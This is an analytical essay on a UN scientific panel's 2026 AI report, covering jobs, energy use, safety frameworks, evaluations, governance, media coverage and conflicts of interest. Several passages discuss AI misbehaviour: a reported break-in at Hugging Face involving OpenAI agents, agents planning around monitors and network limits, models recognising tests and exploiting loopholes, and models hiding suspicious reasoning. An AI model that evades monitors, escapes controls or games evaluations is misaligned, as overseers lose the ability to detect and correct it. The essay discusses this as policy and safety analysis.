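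The Danish study is good evidence that firms' own use of chatbots didn't cause the early decline in Denmark, which makes it harder to blame AI for the whole American gap. Most of that gap had opened by July 2025, and the study offers little evidence about the widening since then.

It also offers some support for the J-curve. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work. In the earlier version by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), users saved an average of only 3% of their working time, so a large effect on pay was unlikely anyway. The firms' financial records ended in 2022, so it is unknown whether these workplaces became more productive.

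### Layoffs blamed on AI, and new kinds of work

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The job market has stalled, but there is no mass unemployment. These figures could easily hide what is happening to people starting their careers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the 11% fall in employment among those exposed to AI reduced the sample's total jobs by at most about 0.6%.

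Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend, though laid-off customer service workers are unlikely to get those jobs.

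The panel warns that "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, is particularly common in layoff announcements. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. The count of 208,000 therefore probably overstates the layoffs that AI caused. But it misses jobs that companies never advertised, where American payroll data show the decline. Researchers would learn more from asking companies which tasks AI took over and whether anyone else now does them.

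On the hopeful side, the panel notes that economies create new work. A 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940 (the panel's summary incorrectly gives the year as 1945). Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.8% of employment moving into new kinds of work each year. That pace might be too slow if AI took over old tasks within a decade. The figure also doesn't show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones, or whether the new ones paid as well.

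### Electricity, water and minerals

Training a model takes a large amount of electricity over weeks or months. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 90 days, and each draws one kilowatt including its share of the other equipment. If cooling and power losses add 20%, training uses

100,000 × 1 kW × 2,160 hours × 1.2 ≈ 259 million kWh

Each use of the model takes little electricity, but the total keeps growing. If an answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and people request five billion a day, answering them will have used more electricity than training the model after about 170 days. Agents shorten that time because one job can involve hundreds of steps. These are round numbers for illustration, and real models vary greatly.

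Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. Cooling without evaporation saves water but usually takes more electricity. Power stations often use water too, as do chip factories, which rinse silicon wafers with very pure water. The chips, wiring and backup batteries in data centres contain copper and scarcer minerals, and extracting these can pollute places far from the people who use the AI. Operators replace chips after a few years to get faster ones, which adds to electronic waste.

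The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Use would grow by about 16% a year, and AI facilities would account for roughly three quarters of the increase.

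Even then, data centres would use only around 3% of the world's electricity. The strain is local, because companies build many of them close together. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. Delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment also limit growth.

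More efficient models won't necessarily reduce AI's total energy use. If the energy per answer halves and people ask for three times as many answers, consumption rises by 50%. The panel warns of such rebound effects and says that standard ways of measuring and reporting AI's environmental impact, from mining to disposal, are still lacking.

Electricity use is the easiest environmental effect to estimate, because data centres pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. But a data centre's total doesn't show how much went to AI rather than other computing, or to training models rather than running them. Emissions depend on which power stations supply the extra electricity, and the harm from using water depends on how scarce it is locally. A company that reported only a worldwide average per answer could leave out all of this, along with the effects of mining the materials for its chips and manufacturing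 them.

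## The gap between what AI can do and how its risks are managed

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". No instrument measures how close AI is to causing a catastrophe. In the panel's press release, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either by itself or through malicious users.

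The panel claims that the gap could lead to a catastrophe, but does not estimate how likely that is. Bengio says that nobody has shown the risk to be zero or even small. Both statements would be true whether the chance of a catastrophe were one in 100,000 or one in three, so neither means that scientists expect one.

The panel also doesn't define "catastrophic", which could cover anything from a long national power cut to human extinction. The closest claim in the body of the report is that AI development "is already exceeding risk mitigation and governance capacity". This claim is easier to check because it is about the present.

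### An argument with four premises

The panel doesn't set out its argument in one place, but one can assemble it from several chapters:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast.
2. Safeguards are improving more slowly.
3. Some failures can't be undone.
4. Evidence of danger arrives after companies and governments have had to decide.

If all four are true, a company could release a system with a dangerous ability before anyone knows how to control it, and there might be no way to correct the mistake.

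The least doubtful premise is that AI is progressing quickly. The panel's chart shows agents' time horizons doubling every 4.6 months, and METR has since measured a doubling time of 3.6 months.

It is harder to show that safeguards are improving more slowly, because there is no common unit for measuring them. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a count of documents doesn't measure protection. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that language models' usefulness to hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The backlog of unpatched software flaws is consistent with this. Safeguards are probably improving more slowly than capabilities in hacking and AI agents, but the panel has no measurement of how much more slowly.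 The difference in speed isn't necessarily dangerous either, as long as safeguards remain good enough to control the risks.

Only some failures are irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and Hugging Face shut out its intruder. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, or a virus that has spread. The panel writes only that mistakes "are not always reversible". Its argument is therefore strongest for engineered pandemics and agents that escape human control, and much weaker for biased lending or job losses, which are serious but leave time for correction.

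The premise that evidence arrives late has better support than the panel knew when it published. The report came out on 1 July, in the middle of the period that METR and Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI. The best real example of the loss of control that the panel's forty experts had written about was already under way, but they had no way of knowing because Hugging Face didn't disclose the break-in until 16 July.

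Together, the premises support saying that a limited set of dangers "may" occur, but they don't establish how likely those dangers are. For models that already exist, the best outside judgement is fairly reassuring. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to confidential data agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. The review concerned the dangers of AI doing AI research, so it doesn't settle the risk of misuse. But the panel's warning begins with "Looking ahead", so it probably concerns later models.

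### Does "no guarantee" prove too much?

Taken literally, Bengio's statement is true of AI and of nearly every other technology. Science can't guarantee that the next flight will land safely or that a new drug has no fatal side effects. If the lack of a guarantee were a reason to stop, almost everything would have to stop. The same reasoning would even count against slowing AI down, since nobody can guarantee that a delay wouldn't deprive the world of a vaccine it later needs.

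Other dangerous technologies aren't guaranteed to be safe, but they have a credible upper limit on their risk. US aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a chance of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers estimate this chance by measuring how often individual parts fail and multiplying the probabilities, rather than by flying for a billion hours. For example, if a plane crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of a crash in that hour is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

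The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose an AI agent has three safeguards: its training, a monitor and a restricted network. If each fails in 1% of dangerous situations, independently of the others, all three fail in one situation in a million. But suppose that in 0.5% of situations the agent understands all three and plans around them. Then

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.005

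That is one in 200, or 5,000 times worse. The panel raised this problem in September, when it questioned whether today's safeguards will work "once agents can understand them and plan around them". The 0.5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any advanced agent, whereas an aircraft engineer can at least test whether one hydraulic system tends to fail when another does.

So it is more useful to read "no guarantee" as "no credible upper limit", which does distinguish AI from commercial aviation. Early aircraft had no such limit either, but each crash killed only a few people, so the world could tolerate crashes while engineers learned from them. The reply therefore holds only if some AI failures can't be undone. It supports measuring the risk and taking more care where the possible losses are greatest, but it doesn't show by itself that companies should stop building AI.

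### How companies decide that a model is safe enough

In a typical safety framework, a company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets the level of ability at which that danger would become serious. It tests each new model against this threshold and promises specific safeguards if the model reaches it. People often call these promises "if-then commitments".

The panel's main complaint is that developers define the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A company under pressure to release a model can move the threshold, choose an easier test or interpret an unclear result in its own favour. This can happen without bad faith, because the results are often unclear.

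Safeguards also take time to build, so a company needs a warning before a model becomes dangerous. If the safeguards take D months and the relevant ability doubles every d months, the warning has to come at

warning level = dangerous level / 2^(D/d)

If the company needs six months to prepare, it needs a warning at about 55% of the dangerous level when the doubling time is seven months, and at about 32% when it is 3.6 months. A company that set its warning level when progress was slower may now get the warning too late.

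METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The risk could still be low, since the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. But even experts who saw the confidential evidence couldn't settle whether the models had crossed it. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing, which is long enough for agents' time horizons to double at the latest rate.

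### Where the tests fail

Benchmarks that have become too easy are a more serious problem for safety than for customers, because evaluators need to know what a model can't do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but didn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved.

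METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at a leading AI company. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success, and its results fitted the existing trend. Anthropic also supplied a little more evidence. The conclusion was reasonable, but the tests alone couldn't support it, so METR also relied on judgement and on Anthropic's information.

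Test answers can also leak into a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share s of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

measured score = s + (1 − s)a

A model that can really answer 60% of such questions will score 72% if it has memorised 30% of them. This overstates the risk in a test of dangerous abilities, but understates it in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent memorisation, although outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good.

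Models that recognise a test can also distort its results. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Many tests also examine the model without the tools it will use. The panel wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. In the Hugging Face case, whether OpenAI's agents could get out depended on the network around them as well as on the model, so testing the model alone would have missed part of the problem.

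### More than 40 kinds of instrument

The panel counts over 40 types of instrument that governments and companies have for managing AI, from binding laws and technical standards to codes of ethics and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises a limited trial. The body of the report is a better guide to these than the executive summary, which describes "dozens of distinct governance instruments" that are "concentrated among a few corporations". The body refers to types, each of which can have many examples, and says they are concentrated "at the corporate level", which could mean a great many companies.

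According to the panel, these instruments rarely include a measure of their real-world effect. Some include no measurement, while others count only inputs. For example, a company might report that every employee has completed a course on AI ethics, but this doesn't show that its chatbot harms fewer people. To find out whether a new rule reduces harm, the company could introduce it for some products before others and compare the number of harmful incidents.

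The panel admits that there is little evidence on which instruments work, and lists the subject as a possible thematic brief. This makes it hard to accept the panel's claim that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. Without knowing which instruments work, nobody can be confident that the necessary ones exist.

### The evidence dilemma

The panel took the idea of an evidence dilemma from Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to that report, governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The panel explains the harm of waiting but says little about what goes wrong when governments act too early, except that their decisions lack scientific grounding. It could have illustrated that risk well with its own finding about untested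 governance instruments.

The right choice depends on how much a late response could still achieve. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss if a danger is real and nobody acts, p the chance that it is real, and k the share of the loss that a late response would prevent. Assume that acting now prevents the whole loss and that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. Acting now costs C, while waiting costs on average

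p × [(1 − k)L + C]

Take C = 5, L = 100 and p = 10%. If a late response would prevent 90% of the loss, waiting costs 1.5 on average, so it is better to wait. If it would prevent only 20%, waiting costs 8.5, so it is better to act now, even though the danger is no more likely. A government can therefore reasonably wait for better evidence about AI's effect on office productivity while acting early against engineered pathogens.

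Waiting for the panel's next report could take a while. The panel has promised it for 2027 without naming a month. If it comes out in May, ten months after the first, time horizons will have grown in the meantime by a factor of

2^(10/4.6) ≈ 4.5

at the rate in the panel's chart, or

2^(10/3.6) ≈ 6.9

at METR's latest rate. A government that relied on the July report until then would be making rules for agents that can do tasks almost seven times as long as those the panel had in view.

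Thematic briefs reduce this delay. The first came out about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Over those two months, time horizons would have grown by roughly half at the faster rate. The *International AI Safety Report* has the same problem, and added an interim update in October 2025 because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as its authors wrote in Transformer.

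Faster reports don't help much if governments then take a year to decide. Governments can save some of that time by agreeing in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. That would turn a company's if-then commitment into a public rule. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold and run the test, but it wouldn't have to be the developer.

### How the two reports compare

Agreement between the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the panel's report is weak confirmation of either, because the two are not independent. Bengio led the safety report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also lists the safety report twice in its references, under different numbers.

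The international report is the better source on risk management. About 50 of its 220 pages cover the subject, while the UN panel's chapter on governance is three pages long. The international report focuses on the emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. Its writers sent drafts to outside specialists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UN panel had three months to cover a much wider subject, and left broader consultation with outside experts for later.

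The international report also states the dilemma with more restraint, warning of "potentially serious negative impacts" if governments wait, whereas the panel's summary warns of catastrophe. New evidence between February and July might justify the stronger word, but the panel doesn't explain the change.

### What aviation and medicine can teach

The panel suggests several ways to narrow the gap. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, said in the panel's September press release that "we are not starting from zero", because aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have learned to manage dangerous systems. Lu added that those fields' methods may not be enough for more capable agents.

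One remedy is to test AI in working environments, where an agent has to complete a job with real tools, much as aviation regulators certify a whole aircraft as well as its engines. But these tests become more expensive as agents improve. Paying three professionals $100 an hour to each do 100 tasks of 27 hours, to establish how long the tasks take people, would cost $810,000. For tasks 6.9 times as long, it would cost about $5.6 million. Evaluators can probably find the money, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Time is harder to find, because each of the longer tasks would take a person more than a month, and agents would keep improving in the meantime.

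A second remedy is interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside a model. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or train a program to detect signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity. The written reasoning helps only if it reflects what drives the answer. If developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and behave as before. Outsiders can examine internal activity only if the developer gives them deep access.

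Monitoring after release is routine in medicine because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including even one case. AI companies could similarly track how people use their models and what goes wrong. The panel notes, however, that no common standard exists for doing this while protecting users' privacy, and that developers can't see how people use downloaded models.

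Monitoring that begins at release would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the main contributor was a model OpenAI used only internally. In medicine, companies have to report serious unexpected reactions during a drug trial, and an independent committee can recommend stopping the trial. AI developers would need a similar duty during training and internal testing.

The remaining remedy is incident reporting. The panel says that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep incident databases. But the number of incidents can rise even as AI becomes safer to use. If incidents rise from 10 to 30 a year while use grows fivefold, the number of incidents per use falls by 40%. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they know how many hours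 aircraft fly, but AI companies mostly keep their usage figures private.

Aviation also gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings. In July 2026, METR outlined what an outside investigation of an AI incident should establish and what access it might need. This is a useful start, but companies don't have to give investigators that access.

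Even aviation's mature safety system can miss a fatal flaw when the developer largely controls the tests. US regulators had left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Authorities around the world grounded the whole fleet within days of the second crash, but no authority could halt all use of an open-weight model in the same way.

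### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have gained much better access to two leading developers since July. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but can't veto their reports.

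Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence in private and publish their reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is sensible if the public can trust the evaluators.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

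METR's reports of 5 November are some evidence against the charge that it isn't independent. METR published its view that the July models might have crossed Anthropic's own warning line, which was awkward for the company. It also disclosed how heavily Anthropic had redacted its evidence and described what it couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing, even though they can't judge it for themselves. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

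OpenAI announced a similar scheme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire each assess an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR now works inside both companies and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This lets it compare developers as few others can, but it also means anything METR tends to overlook may go unnoticed at both. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

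### Audit deadlines and bills in Washington

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December, the White House set deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

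Oddly, these deadlines require the companies to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, though this may not matter much, since an audit takes longer than a month. A larger weakness is that the accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can still release the model. The accord does extend outside scrutiny to companies that had less of it than Anthropic and OpenAI.

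Three proposals in Congress would change that, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

The proposals differ mainly in how much a company must do before anyone has found a problem. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm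 third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown 32-fold by then, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. The trend may stop sooner, but lawmakers would be unwise to count on that. A law that lets the regulator replace outdated tests would work better under such growth than one that names particular benchmarks.

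## How the report was received and disputed

Much of the news coverage of the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI centred on the word "catastrophic", which came from two statements. The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

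Some news organisations confused the panel's statements with Bengio's. A Reuters story, published in The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), first credited the panel with the warning that there are "no guarantees" against catastrophic harm, then quoted Bengio saying much the same. The Australian broadcaster SBS made the opposite mistake in *UN panel releases first report laying out benefits*, attributing the panel's sentence about the gap to Bengio. That is understandable, because he repeated it almost word for word at the launch, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

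Headlines changed the meaning further. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* replaced "cannot guarantee" with "could cause". The Jerusalem Post's page title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, describes a warning that nobody on the panel gave. Someone presumably garbled Bengio's sentence, which said that science can't provide the guarantee. The headline above the article is accurate, and the text is the Reuters story.

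The UN's news service misattributed a quotation. Kawamori attributes to Ressa the statement that the cost of waiting is rising, but the press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), attributes it to Guterres. The mistake matters a little because Guterres is free to urge governments to act, whereas the panel is not supposed to prescribe policy.

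Other outlets were calmer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, began with the report's release and its seven subjects, and put Bengio's warning further down. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) led with the slowness of governments. The Standard included both benefits and risks in its headline, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. UN News (2026) covered unequal access to AI and the concentration of computing power.

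Ressa, as well as the press, contributed to the alarm. At the launch, she offered reporters "3 headlines": the pace isn't slowing, power is concentrating, and control isn't guaranteed. None of them concerned a benefit, although she and Bengio both mentioned benefits elsewhere in their remarks. She also called the findings "the minimum we all agree on", which SBS repeated. That overstates the agreement, since the report's disclaimer says no member has to endorse every point.

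### What the news stories left out

The Reuters, SBS and Xinhua stories omit the estimate that AI tools turned photographs of 1.2 million children into sexual images in a year. They also omit the harm that flattering chatbots can do, which eWeek covered. These are among the report's best-documented present dangers, whereas nobody can estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

Coverage also left out much of the uncertainty. Bengio told reporters that AI companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the next month, or that progress could continue exponentially, and that he didn't know which would happen. Reuters mentioned that productivity gains might not spread through the economy, but it also wrote that AI's "task complexity" doubles every four to seven months. The underlying study measured only the length of software tasks that agents can complete.

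### Coverage in Italy and in Italian

The first question at the launch came from a correspondent for ANSA, Italy's main news agency. She pointed out that the United States and China control about 90% of AI computing power, and asked what commitment the panel would seek in Geneva to keep its warning from becoming "another unenforced framework". Ressa answered that the panel supplies facts and governments decide what to do.

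Several stories for Italian readers nevertheless presented the report as a call for regulation. On 2 July the education site Orizzonte Scuola said in a headline that AI was developing too fast, that rules were needed, and that schools and society were at risk. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale il report Onu scuote i governi* (2026) copied the headline. The weekly Panorama's headline described AI as running faster than the rules that should stop it, though the panel doesn't propose stopping AI. But in the introduction to the Panorama article, *L'ONU avverte*, Perna (2026) mentioned scientific discovery, agents, concentrated power, disinformation and loss of control, a wider range than most short reports covered.

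SBS also published its story in Italian and English side by side, for people learning Italian. The story ends with a blunt warning to governments that regulation has to catch up. The English version calls this "its warning", apparently meaning the panel's. The Italian *il suo monito* can also mean "his warning", and because it comes straight after a quotation from Bengio, a reader would probably attribute it to him. Readers can check the full report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on the Italian site Agenda Digitale, which hosts a copy.

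By the following week, attention had shifted to Guterres. Sky TG24's *IA, Onu* (2026) led its coverage of Geneva with his statement that ours is the last generation able to set the terms on which people and AI coexist, a claim the panel does not make.

### Why the United States voted against the panel

The political dispute began before the panel had written anything. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. In February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the 40 members, and lost by 117 to 2.

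According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the US representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the panel "as currently constituted", and called it and the Geneva dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

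Taken literally, the objection doesn't fit the panel, which can't regulate anything or even recommend regulation. It makes more sense as a prediction about how others would use the panel's work. At the launch, before the co-chairs had presented any findings, Guterres drew "a single lesson" from the report, that AI's advance without shared rules leaves governments and people with less say. A government that opposes global rules has some reason to object to the body that supplies the evidence for them. But its dispute would be with Guterres's conclusion, and governments need evidence about AI whether or not they want global rules.

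The United States opposed the appointments, but its allies in Europe and Asia voted for them, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Still, the 117 votes in favor came from about 61% of the UN's 193 members, because 72 countries didn't vote.

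Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The UN's summary gives no explanation from Paraguay, which voted with the United States, or from Tunisia, which abstained.

### "Do not wait": Guterres and the Geneva dialogue

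In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments, "Do not wait". The panel itself describes a dilemma, with risks in acting too early as well as too late, so this advice is his own judgement. A reporter from the news agency AFP argued that the panel should go further too, because climate scientists had spent years describing the problem without recommending anything, and that hadn't worked. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different things, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example.

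The Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers.

Guterres made proposals that the panel could not have made under its mandate. He called for a child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the panel's remit.

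The United States took part at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

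China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a focus on building countries' capacity. Jia defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). This would suit many developing countries as well as a country that wants to sell them AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress.

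Governments and other groups had already expressed different priorities during six months of consultations. In the more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has few chips and few AI specialists may reasonably worry more about being left out than about losing control of a system somebody else owns. News coverage that led with catastrophe therefore poorly reflected what most governments wanted to discuss.

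The two-day meeting produced a Co-Chairs' Summary but no treaty or binding commitments. The summary records what participants discussed and where their views seemed to converge. CADE's list of the summary's recurring themes includes the AI divide, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation, but not loss of control.

Tanner and colleagues summarised a later private discussion, where participants were mildly positive. Several thought the panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva session too abstract. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Governments have also been building alternatives. In June, the United States and 34 others signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach, and in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation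 Organization, which China had proposed.

Guterres has since become more specific, asking on 24 November for new global safeguards on AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Il segretario ONU Guterres chiede entro un anno nuove tutele globali* (2026).

### Donors, employers and conflicts of interest

Governments and the AI industry could improperly influence the panel. No government approves the panel's text, but governments and a private foundation pay for some of its work. The donors named in the report are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the family of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

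Tucker and colleagues object that the panel doesn't disclose how much each donor gave, whether the support was money or help in kind, or what conditions came with it. The panel also didn't publish its members' declarations of interests. They say this is "not evidence of capture" and that they don't doubt the members' integrity, but they find it awkward that a panel worried about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fortune made in technology. Their criticism appeared in Tech Policy Press, which disclosed that it has received Omidyar money too.

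According to Oweke, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, which creates the appearance of a conflict of interest. Excluding such people would avoid that, but the panel would lose some of the few experts with inside knowledge of advanced AI systems.

The panel's rules require members to disclose conflicts of interest but leave the detailed procedures to the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, who therefore both write the rules and apply them, possibly to themselves. In February, Britain had urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. Other scientific bodies have stricter arrangements. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and a standing committee confidentially reviews those of the climate panel's authors.

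On 25 September, the British investigative newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work it assesses (Ahmed 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Acknowledging a conflict is different from admitting that it changed the report. The panel's rules require disclosure because members are expected to have conflicts, but unpublished disclosures do little to reassure people outside the UN.

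The public evidence doesn't show that a donor or employer altered any finding. It is hard to say what such influence would look like, because a company's friends might play down the dangers of its products, but some critics think dramatic warnings also help AI companies by making their products seem powerful.

Checking the report's individual claims is more useful than guessing at the panel's motives, because its errors don't consistently favor AI. The summary exaggerates the gains from self-driving laboratories, but the wording on deaths linked to chatbots makes AI look more harmful than the evidence supports. Haste explains these errors better than a hidden sponsor does. Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

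Two cases still show why declarations of interest matter. The panel cited research on AI in Kenyan clinics by one of its members, Bilal Mateen, but not the less favourable trial he helped lead. It also repeated a flattering accuracy figure for a medical assistant from Sber, a Russian bank with majority state ownership. The UN's summary doesn't name the bank Ukraine had in mind in February, and nothing shows who proposed citing the figure. With published declarations and a rule that members don't assess work they have a stake in, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether members' interests influenced what the panel cited.

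Interests can also be intellectual. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. A finding that current designs are dangerous strengthens the case for its research. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and Bengio's views are well known, but a declaration should cover intellectual interests as well as shares and salaries.

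### Does the report exaggerate extreme risks?

Tucker and colleagues think the panel gives too much space to frontier models and catastrophe, and too little to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They suspect the emphasis reflects the research interests of prominent members, and want the panel to explain how it ranked its subjects. This criticism fits the executive summary and the news coverage better than the body of the report, which has substantial material on children, discrimination, jobs and languages. But the request for an explanation is fair, because Bengio has said only that members ranked the subjects they felt best placed to work on. That method would favour whatever the members already study.

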